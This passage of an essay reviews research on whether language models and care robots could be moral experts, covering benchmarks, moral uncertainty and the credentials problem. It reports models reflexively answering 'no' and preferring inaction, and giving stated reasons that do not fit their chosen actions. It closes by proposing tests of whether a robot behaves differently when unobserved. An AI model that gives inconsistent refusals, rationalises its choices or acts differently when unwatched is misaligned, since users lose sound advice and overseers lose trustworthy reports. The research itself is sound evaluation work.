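Comparing a model's verdicts with the average person's avoids the problem of style. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two older models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings rose and fell with the human ones but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. Such exaggeration would be a serious fault in a utilitarian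 judge, who has to know how much worse one act is than another. But a moral expert would also disagree with the average person sometimes, so a gap doesn't by itself show that the model was wrong.

### Picking out what matters

Most test questions pick out the morally relevant details for the model. An experimenter who writes, "A frightened man refuses his heart tablets and asks his carer not to tell his daughter," has already recognised the man's fear, decided that the daughter matters and left out irrelevant details such as the wallpaper. In Blum's subway example, this would be like telling John that the woman with the shopping bags was uncomfortable and then asking whether he should help. Snoswell and colleagues found that nearly all of the 69 papers used cases of this kind. They compare it to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%.

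In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments to see how much difference this makes. In the first, six models and some lay people answered questions about 12 published cases. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each mattered, drew a conclusion and said what further information would help. The second used the same questions with 12 unpublished cases, in which the researchers had removed morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant detail. Nearly 600 raters in each experiment chose between pairs of answers.

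The table converts the published results into the chance that a rater would prefer a model's list of relevant features to a lay person's. A tie would be 50%, and a dash means the difference wasn't statistically significant.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
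| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

No model did worse than the lay people on the published cases, but three did worse when they had to find the relevant features themselves. Two of those three also did worse at weighting the features. All six models explained why features mattered, and drew conclusions from them, about as well as the lay people did. We would expect this pattern from a system that, like John, has learned many principles but doesn't always recognize when they apply.

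The differences are modest, since even Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won about two comparisons in five. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers to each case, so the models were competing with better-than-average lay answers. Because GPT-4o helped rewrite the new cases, its result on them may be too favourable.

The second experiment also included professional moral philosophers, who did no better than the lay people on any of the questions. Philosophers may have no special skill with ordinary dilemmas, or the raters, who were also members of the public, may have failed to recognise better answers when philosophers gave them. If the second explanation is right, the raters might also fail to recognise a better answer from a machine.

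Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In their test, which used no human raters, each model listed the relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then listed them again after the researchers had added a distracting story, irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation. If a model can tell which features are relevant, its two lists should have much the same content.

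The researchers measured this with a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, whereas lists for unrelated cases averaged about 0.61. The number of features often changed, but the content mostly didn't. A much smaller model from 2024, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored close to the level for unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

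But a model can be stable without being accurate. As Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, a model that answered "consent, harm and fairness" to every question would be perfectly stable but useless. An average can also hide an important omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of the old man's case, and nine of them have close matches in its second list, scoring 0.87. The second list leaves out the tenth feature, his fear, so the nearest match scores only 0.61. The average falls from 0.87 to 0.84, which still looks like success. The study also compared each model only with itself, so it doesn't show whether the newer models have overtaken people.

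A model might also notice the right things but judge badly. Zhu and Lazar mention an experiment by Shaw and colleagues (2026) in which irrelevant emotional material shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. The distracting stories in the newer study came from that experiment. The two results are compatible because Shaw's group measured verdicts, while Kilov's measured the features that models listed. After reading a sad story, a model might list the same facts about a theft but judge the thief more harshly.

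### Whether the reasons are any good

A list of features won't help the carer unless the model can reason from it to sensible advice. The benchmark *MoReBench* (2025) scores this reasoning instead of the verdict. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote about 23 criteria for each of 1,000 dilemmas and weighted them by importance. Another language model then checked which criteria each tested model had met in the text it generated before its final answer.

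Fourteen models did well at avoiding harmful recommendations, with scores between 72% and 85.5%. They did worse on the criteria for combining different considerations logically. Qwen3-235B did best, meeting 65.1% of these criteria, followed by GPT-5 with 51.5%, Claude Opus 4.1 with 43.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 26.9%. In a case about an AI chess tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that pupils who rely on the tutor may stop thinking for themselves and so play worse in their next tournament. A smaller version of GPT-5 made the connection. Claude Opus 4.1 met only 32.3% of the criteria for helpfulness, because its responses often introduced a balanced analysis but didn't reach concrete steps.

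These percentages look worse than they are. The researchers also asked experts to write high-quality analyses of 30 of the dilemmas, in about 500 words each. The experts averaged only 0.53 out of a possible 1, or 0.55 when they argued for the opposite conclusion. Nobody writing a short essay mentions everything that a list of 23 criteria could contain. The comparison between companies is also shaky, since some release only a summary of a model's reasoning.

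Zhu and Lazar think the test underestimates the models because the philosophers had to list everything that mattered, while the models had to write an analysis, which follows one line of thought and leaves things out. They therefore gave the models the philosophers' task for 100 of the dilemmas. The table shows each model's score for an ordinary answer beside the percentage of the philosophers' criteria, weighted by importance, that its list covered.

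| Model | Own list of criteria | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Both large and small models did very well, and LLaMA 3.1 8B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the considerations that matter. But a long list of standard items, such as consent, fairness and the effect on third parties, may cover most dilemmas no matter which model writes it. The ordinary answers separated large models from small ones much more clearly, and they are probably the better test of judgment, because judgment involves deciding what to leave out.

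Zhu and Lazar also found that, on the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have most to add, the lists from 11 models contained 5,748 considerations that the philosophers had missed, while the philosophers had 2,542 that the models had missed. For the same reason, this is less impressive than it sounds. A carer with a frightened man in front of her needs the two or three considerations that should decide what she does, not forty. Zhu and Lazar's more telling finding is that 44% of the philosophers' work broke the test's own rule about how general the criteria should be. Correcting this raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

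A model may also give good moral reasons that have little to do with what it recommends. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described moral development as moving from self-interested reasoning, through loyalty to a group, to universal principles. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models overwhelmingly used the language of Kohlberg's two highest stages, regardless of their size or how the researchers prompted them. This is roughly the reverse of the human pattern. In some of the models, the stated reasons didn't fit the chosen action. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that the models learned in training to sound mature, though it notes that the evidence is only correlational.

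Snoswell and colleagues found that 33 of the 69 papers they reviewed asked models to justify their verdicts, but none checked whether the verdicts depended on those justifications. To check, researchers would have to change the facts of each case, as the carer could with her robot. They would need many versions of each case because moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, some of them morally irrelevant. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, drawing on a road map by Haas and colleagues.

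### The same question in different words

Language models, like moral philosophers, can change their answers when a problem is reworded, and some are more sensitive to wording than people in general.

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. According to Dolan, the first of its four experiments gave 285 Americans and the models 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and 9 problems in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

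The models also tended to answer "no", even when the question was reversed. If the carer asks, "Should I ring his daughter?", a model may answer "no". If she then asks, "Should I keep this from his daughter?", it may answer "no" again, which gives her opposite advice about the same choice. In an experiment with 474 new participants, people's answers remained fairly stable across logically equivalent versions like these, while the models' answers did not. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas from an internet forum, where the human participants showed neither. According to an abstract of an earlier version by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, GPT-4o was an exception and did not tend to answer "no".

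The seriousness of omission bias depends on which moral theory is correct. For a utilitarian, it is a mistake, because a death that someone could have prevented counts as much as one she caused. Many duty-based theories treat causing harm as worse than allowing it, so a preference for inaction would sometimes be right. But the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, which is hard to justify on such a theory. The tendency to answer "no" is a fault on any theory, because the right act is the same if the facts and the options are the same, as even a particularist can accept.

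In the last experiment, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases. They compared a version of Llama 3.1 that had only learned to predict text with one that had been further trained as a chatbot. The chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the text-prediction version didn't, and neither did a third version trained on data from psychology experiments. So the biases seem to come from the stage of training in which developers reward answers that people approve of. Someone who rates one answer at a time may well approve of a cautious "no" without seeing that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question.

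Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't stand, because the way researchers had presented the options affected the results.

Some of this looks fixable, because a designer could have the robot answer each question in several forms and act only if the answers agree. People can't easily do this, since they remember their first answer. But it would help only if the robot had something sensible to do when its answers conflicted. Doing nothing wouldn't avoid the choice in the old man's case, because it is one of the two options.

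### Calculation, perception and robots

Language models scored about as well on Kantian reasoning as on utilitarian reasoning in *MoReBench*, though we might expect them to be best at utilitarian reasoning if utilitarianism suits machines. The benchmark includes 150 cases in which a model has to reason according to a particular theory. The average score was 64.8% for Bentham's utilitarianism, 65.9% for Kant's ethics and 58.0% for Aristotle's. Scores varied much more between models than between theories. On virtue ethics, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7%. *MoReBench* suggests that models may do better at utilitarian and Kantian reasoning because these are more common in the academic literature, or because training methods favour them. The scores don't show that a model has practical wisdom or calculates utility, since it can write a good essay in the manner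 of Aristotle or Bentham without doing either.

Utilitarian answers don't show skill at calculation either. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 answers from each of two models on whether to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one. GPT-4o recommended diverting it in 41.5% of its answers and advised against it in 30.7%, so it could give opposite advice on different occasions. The later reasoning model, o1-mini, recommended diverting it in 99.2%. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never recommended pushing him, but o1-mini recommended it in 40.1% of its answers. o1-mini does look more utilitarian, but the question already states who will die in each case, so choosing the utilitarian answer only requires comparing one death with several.

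To test utilitarian judgment properly, researchers would have a model forecast how the old man and his daughter would react to a phone call, then compare the forecast with what happened. None of these studies did this. Scores on standard mathematics and coding tests are a poor substitute, since they had almost no correlation with the same models' *MoReBench* scores.

The best evidence in favour of a utilitarian machine concerns impartiality. Cheung and colleagues found that the models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, for instance in recommending donations to people in greater need. If everyone's well-being counts equally, this is an improvement on ordinary human judgment. But a model gives up nothing when it recommends a donation, and the researchers suspect that the altruism comes from training models to seem helpful and harmless.

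The studies of irrelevant detail bear most directly on perception, but they used only text, and a writer who includes "he looked at the floor" has already picked out the movement as worth mentioning. Zhu and Lazar describe EgoNormia, a test in which Rezaei and colleagues (2025) showed models videos filmed from a person's point of view and asked about the social norms that applied. The best models did far worse than humans. This is close to testing whether someone watching a film of a hospital ward would notice the frightened man in the corner bed. But as Snoswell and colleagues object, someone has cut each clip around the moment that matters, so the test can't show whether a model would notice that moment during an ordinary day.

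People's ratings of written advice don't show how well a model can calculate consequences or perceive the morally important facts. A reader who admires a reply to a letter can't tell whether the reply's predictions would have come true, or whether the letter writer left out the most important fact.

Very little of this research tests anything like a robot. Only 5 of the 69 papers in Snoswell's survey used anything other than text, and only 2 let a model make a series of choices in a situation that changed in response. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares many models with people on dilemmas about self-driving cars, but the models only chose between descriptions of accidents. Winfield's small wheeled robots acted in the physical world, but danger was the only moral consideration they used.

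A robot in the old man's kitchen would face a harder version of each test. Nobody would describe his situation to the robot or tell it that a moral question had arisen. It would have to notice his refusal among hours of breakfast, television and small talk. It also couldn't just describe both sides, because it would have to decide what to do before the time for his tablets had passed.

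## How to recognise a robot moral expert when the correct theory is unknown

Suppose a manufacturer advertises the robot in the old man's kitchen as a moral expert, and his daughter wants to know whether to believe it. She could ask for its test results, but those depend on the examiner's moral theory. A utilitarian examiner would give marks for choosing the act with the best expected consequences, while a Kantian examiner would give marks for respecting every duty.

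Suppose a test has 100 cases, each with two possible acts, and the two theories agree about 80 of them. A robot that maximised well-being perfectly would score 100 with the utilitarian examiner and 80 with the Kantian. A robot that followed Kantian duties perfectly would score 80 with the utilitarian and 100 with the Kantian. Each maker could hire the examiner who shared its theory and advertise a perfect score. If the examiners used only the 80 cases on which the theories agree, both robots would get full marks, and the daughter would learn nothing about the other 20, where her choice of robot matters.

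### The credentials problem

People face the same difficulty with human advisers, which Cholbi calls the credentials problem. Moral experts don't need moral advice from others, and the people who do need it don't know enough to tell whether it is correct. A layperson believes a physicist's claim mostly because an expert made it, so she needs some other way to know that he is an expert. In medicine, degrees and licences provide one. Ethics has no equivalent, and Mintz-Woo adds that even if one group did hold the correct moral position more often than others, we would have no generally reliable way to identify that group.

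Cholbi also distinguishes having unusual moral knowledge from deserving other people's trust. A robot could have that knowledge, and so be an expert, without anyone having good grounds to trust or consult it.

In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath how anyone could identify a moral expert. She compared ethics with weather forecasting. If an app predicts rain in the next half hour, you can go outside and see whether it was right, without knowing any meteorology. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, reach different answers in ethics, and we have no similar way to check who is right. We have to use our own moral judgment, which is what we were hoping to improve. Somebody with no sense of direction can still find a good guide, as Pierson and Gibert point out, but somebody with bad moral judgment will tend to choose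 advisers who share it.

McGrath doubts whether we can identify the better judges, not whether they exist. She also thinks ethics differs from forecasting only in degree, because moral life provides some feedback. For instance, unrest in a society is some evidence that it is unjust.

### Track records, explanations and agreement

McGrath suggests assessing advisers by how often we later come round to their views, as the hot-tempered man did with his calmer friend. The daughter could test the robot this way by writing down both opinions whenever they disagree and checking a year later which ones she accepts. But if the robot talks to her every day, she may come round because it is persuasive. She could improve the test by sealing the robot's verdicts when it makes them, so that it can't argue for them in the meantime.

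Pierson and Gibert wondered whether whole traditions could be judged by their track records. The utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were ahead of their time, Bentham about animals and Mill about women. McGrath agreed that such successes count in favour of utilitarianism, but said that we would have to compare them with the records of Kantians and virtue ethicists. We would also have to count the failures, since a tradition could be right about ten of the hundred reforms it proposed and still be an unreliable guide.

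Past moral disputes, such as the one over slavery, are a poor test for a language model because its training data already contains the answers. Researchers could instead train a model only on texts from before 1750, when most writers accepted slavery, and see which practices it condemned. They would also have to count the acceptable practices it condemned, because a model that objected to everything would condemn slavery too.

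Even this test assumes that our present verdicts are correct. McGrath observes, in a passage quoted in Phillips's (2020) review of her book *Moral Knowledge*, that the claim that slavery is unjust would once have seemed "obviously false to countless human beings" who fully understood it. Some of today's settled verdicts may be just as mistaken, and a robot that correctly rejected them would get a lower score, as it would have in GenEth's test.

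Phillips thinks it is harder to doubt claims like Ross's, such as that we have a reason not to do an act if it causes pain. But particularists reject even that as a general claim, so an examiner who wanted everyone's agreement would have to use verdicts on particular cases.

We can also assess an adviser by its explanations. Rodríguez‑López and Rueda reply to the credentials problem that non-experts have a lot of moral practice and can recognise a good argument. They can certainly check some arguments. If the robot says that the old man is refusing his tablets because they make him dizzy, his daughter can ask him. But McGrath points out that professors who argue well and know all the theories still contradict each other, so these skills don't make a person reliable. She adds that an undergraduate who had paid attention in an introductory course would meet Singer's criteria for a moral expert.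 Good explanations are even weaker evidence of reliability in a language model, which may have learned to write them because people like them.

Rodríguez‑López and Rueda also suggest looking at how people fare after taking a robot's advice. A utilitarian would welcome this test if it included everyone the advice affected. A Kantian would give it less weight, because someone who follows good advice to tell the truth may lose their job.

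Agreement between theories looks more promising, at least in hospitals. Harvard Medical School's *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* lists several points on which clinical ethicists agree. For example, a patient with the capacity to decide may refuse any treatment, and someone who decides for a patient should express the patient's wishes. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about facts, such as whether the patient has that capacity or is in pain. The article also holds that an ethicist's competence doesn't depend on which moral theory is correct. If so, a robot could show competence in clinical ethics before anyone knew which theory was correct. However, clinical ethicists read the same textbooks and work under similar laws, which may explain part of their agreement.

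### How much the choice of theory matters

We can estimate the overall chance that robots will become moral experts without knowing which moral theory is correct. We multiply our credence in each theory, which is how probable we think it is that the theory is true, by the chance that a robot could become an expert judge if it were true. Then we add up the results. The figures below are invented.

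| Theory | Credence | Chance of robot expertise if true | Result | Result if credence in utilitarianism is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 40% | 80% | 32% | 8% |
| Duty-based theory | 30% | 60% | 18% | 27% |
| Virtue ethics | 20% | 30% | 6% | 9% |
| Particularism | 10% | 20% | 2% | 3% |
| Overall | 100% | | **58%** | **47%** |

In the last column, the person divides the credence taken from utilitarianism proportionally among the other theories, raising them to 45%, 30% and 15%. Utilitarianism has gone from the most likely theory to the least likely in the person's view, but the overall chance of robot expertise has fallen by only 11 percentage points because robots still have some chance of expertise under the other theories.

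The effect would be even smaller if all the theories required similar abilities, such as noticing that the old man is humiliated. Suppose the four chances were then closer together, at 50%, 45%, 40% and 35%. Lowering credence in utilitarianism from its original level to 10% would reduce the overall chance from 45% to 42.5%. Someone who believed these figures would learn more about robots' prospects from research on perception than from a proof that utilitarianism was false.

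The numbers illustrate how the answer depends on the theory and are not a forecast. The calculation assumes that exactly one of the four theories is correct, but a follower of Aristotle might accept both virtue ethics and particularism, and there may be no moral truths at all.

### Choosing an act without knowing the theory

That calculation is no help to the old man's robot, which has to choose an act this morning although its designers don't know which theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend *maximising expected choiceworthiness* where the theories allow it. An act's choiceworthiness on a theory is how strongly the theory supports choosing it. The expected choiceworthiness of an act *a* is

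EC(*a*) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(*a*)

where C(Tᵢ) is the agent's credence in theory Tᵢ and CWᵢ(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of *a* on that theory. The formula works like the utilitarian one for expected well-being, with theories in place of outcomes.

Suppose the robot could hide the tablets in the man's porridge without anyone finding out. Again using invented values, suppose it has a credence of 60% in utilitarianism and 40% in a duty-based theory on which the deception is wrong.

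| Act | Utilitarianism (60%) | Duty-based theory (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the tablets | 10 | −10 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Offer them openly again | 6 | 0 | 3.6 + 0 = **3.6** |

The robot should offer the tablets openly, even though it thinks the theory that favours hiding them is more likely to be true. Deceiving him would be a worse mistake if the duty-based theory is correct than offering the tablets openly would be if the other theory is correct.

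The main objection is that the two columns may not use the same units. If we halve the numbers for the duty-based theory, hiding the tablets scores 4 and offering them openly still scores 3.6, so the robot should hide them. This reverses the robot's decision, even though hiding the tablets is still wrong under the duty-based theory and offering them is still better. Utilitarianism measures acts by well-being, and it is hard to see what could determine how much well-being matters as much as one deception. If the duty-based theory forbids deception absolutely, a programmer might enter minus infinity, and the robot would then never hide the tablets, even if its credence in that theory were one in a million.

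MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept that some theories aren't comparable in this way. For theories that at least measure how much better one act is than another, they suggest rescaling each theory so that its values have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. If the robot considers only the two acts in the table, the difference between them is then the same size under each theory, so the robot always follows the more probable theory and, in this case, gives the old man his tablets in the porridge. A virtue ethicist may object that a wise carer doesn't assign a number to each act.

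A robot could follow either method perfectly without being a moral expert. If utilitarianism is true, hiding the tablets was the right act, and the robot that offered them openly was cautious but wrong. Similarly, the doctor who gives her patient the safe treatment knows that one of the risky ones would be better. An examiner therefore has to decide whether to give marks for the right act or for a sensible choice made without knowing which act is right.

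### A robot that disagrees with nearly everyone

A moral expert should sometimes reject what most people think, but a badly designed robot would do so too. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, examines an argument of McGrath's which implies that we should hardly ever side with the robot against the majority. The argument rests on the assumptions that we should give the opinion of an equally good judge the same weight as our own, and that we should regard everyone as an equally good judge of moral questions, since we have no "independent check" to show otherwise. Sherman points out that we would then have to think ourselves probably wrong whenever a large majority disagreed with us. For example, he tentatively sees nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but a large majority in a 2014 American poll thought it wrong. If their views were typical, he would have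 to become highly confident that they were right.

King (2011) argues in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge* that McGrath's key premise is poorly supported and probably false. According to Sherman, McGrath accepted King's point that the campaigners against slavery, though a small minority for a long time, had good reason to believe that money from the slave trade had distorted their opponents' judgment. McGrath then asked whether anyone could say the same about a present controversy. Sherman thinks supporters of same-sex marriage and of equality between the sexes may be able to.

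When a robot disagrees with the majority, which of them is more likely to be right depends on how reliable each is. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the majority is right 95% of the time and the robot 90% of the time, and that they make their mistakes independently. The robot will be right and the majority wrong on 4.5% of questions (0.9 × 0.05), while the majority will be right and the robot wrong on 9.5% (0.95 × 0.1). The robot is therefore right in only about 32% of their disagreements. But suppose that on one topic self-interest lowers the majority's accuracy to 60%, while the robot's stays at 90%. The two figures become 36% and 6%, and the robot is right in about 86% of their disagreements.

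A robot could give people good reason to believe it over nearly everyone else if it could show that something had distorted the others' judgment. Suppose nearly all carers ring the family whenever a patient misses a dose, and the robot says this is usually wrong. It might point out that relatives want reassurance, managers are afraid of complaints, and nobody has asked the patients. Researchers could then ask them. If most said they had felt betrayed and had started to hide their refusals, the robot's view would look much more plausible than it did at first.

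A robot that judged it wrong to ring the family would still face a kind of resistance that McGrath describes. If kind and conscientious carers all ring the family, that is some evidence that ringing isn't wrong. But the same reasoning would have supported every bad practice that decent people once shared.

Sometimes there is no distortion in our judgment that everyone would recognise. A robot might advise a doctor to kill one healthy man and give his organs to five patients. Self-interest doesn't explain why we refuse, because five people would be saved for each one killed, so most of us would be more likely to need an organ than to be killed for one. The robot could say that horror has distorted our judgment. A utilitarian might agree, but an Aristotelian would answer that the horror is how a decent person perceives what is wrong with the killing. They can't settle whether horror is a distortion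 without first settling much of the dispute between their theories, so if the robot were right, we would probably have no way to tell.

### Tests that a utilitarian and a particularist could both accept

We can use a test without settling that dispute if both sides agree that any good judge would pass it. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers, 52 of which compared models' verdicts with a reference answer. They think no such answer is available for most complex moral questions, and they propose testing whether a model is *reasonable*. A reasonable model would reach verdicts within an acceptable range, support them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make understandable mistakes.

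This standard suits a machine that has to operate among people who disagree, but it is less suited to finding an expert. A robot that had condemned slavery in 1700 might have failed the first condition. A particularist would also ask who decides which cases are similar, but could accept the narrower test of whether a verdict stays the same when researchers reword the question.

Cases on which all moral theories agree tend to be easy, so judging them correctly shows competence rather than expertise. But such a case can be hard if people overlook something that everyone later agrees is important. For example, researchers could show robots and experienced nurses an eight-hour film of a hospital ward in which one patient hides his terror of going home, and only tells the researchers about it later. They could then count how many robots and nurses noticed his fear unprompted. A utilitarian would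 care about the fear because it affects his well-being, and a particularist could agree that it matters here without thinking that fear always matters. A robot that regularly did better than the nurses would have shown that it was better than most people at noticing what matters, a skill every good moral judge needs.

Both could also accept testing whether the robot predicts people's reactions to a phone call better than human carers do. This test has the independent check that McGrath finds missing in ethics, because we can observe whether the old man stops speaking to the robot. It doesn't show whether making the call was right, but someone who can't foresee his reaction is unlikely to judge well on either view.

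Knowing when to ask for more information is also worth testing. Only 3 of the 69 papers tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more. An examiner could describe the morning when the old man refuses his tablets but leave out his reason, which is that he has to speak at a friend's funeral. A good judge would ask why he was refusing them today when he had taken them yesterday.

A con man might pass all of these tests, since he would see that the patient was frightened, predict the patient's reaction, and ask excellent questions. The tests must therefore also tempt the robot to do something that is wrong under all of the theories, such as selling the patient a service contract he doesn't need in exchange for a reward. The robot must face this temptation when it has no reason to think anyone is watching.
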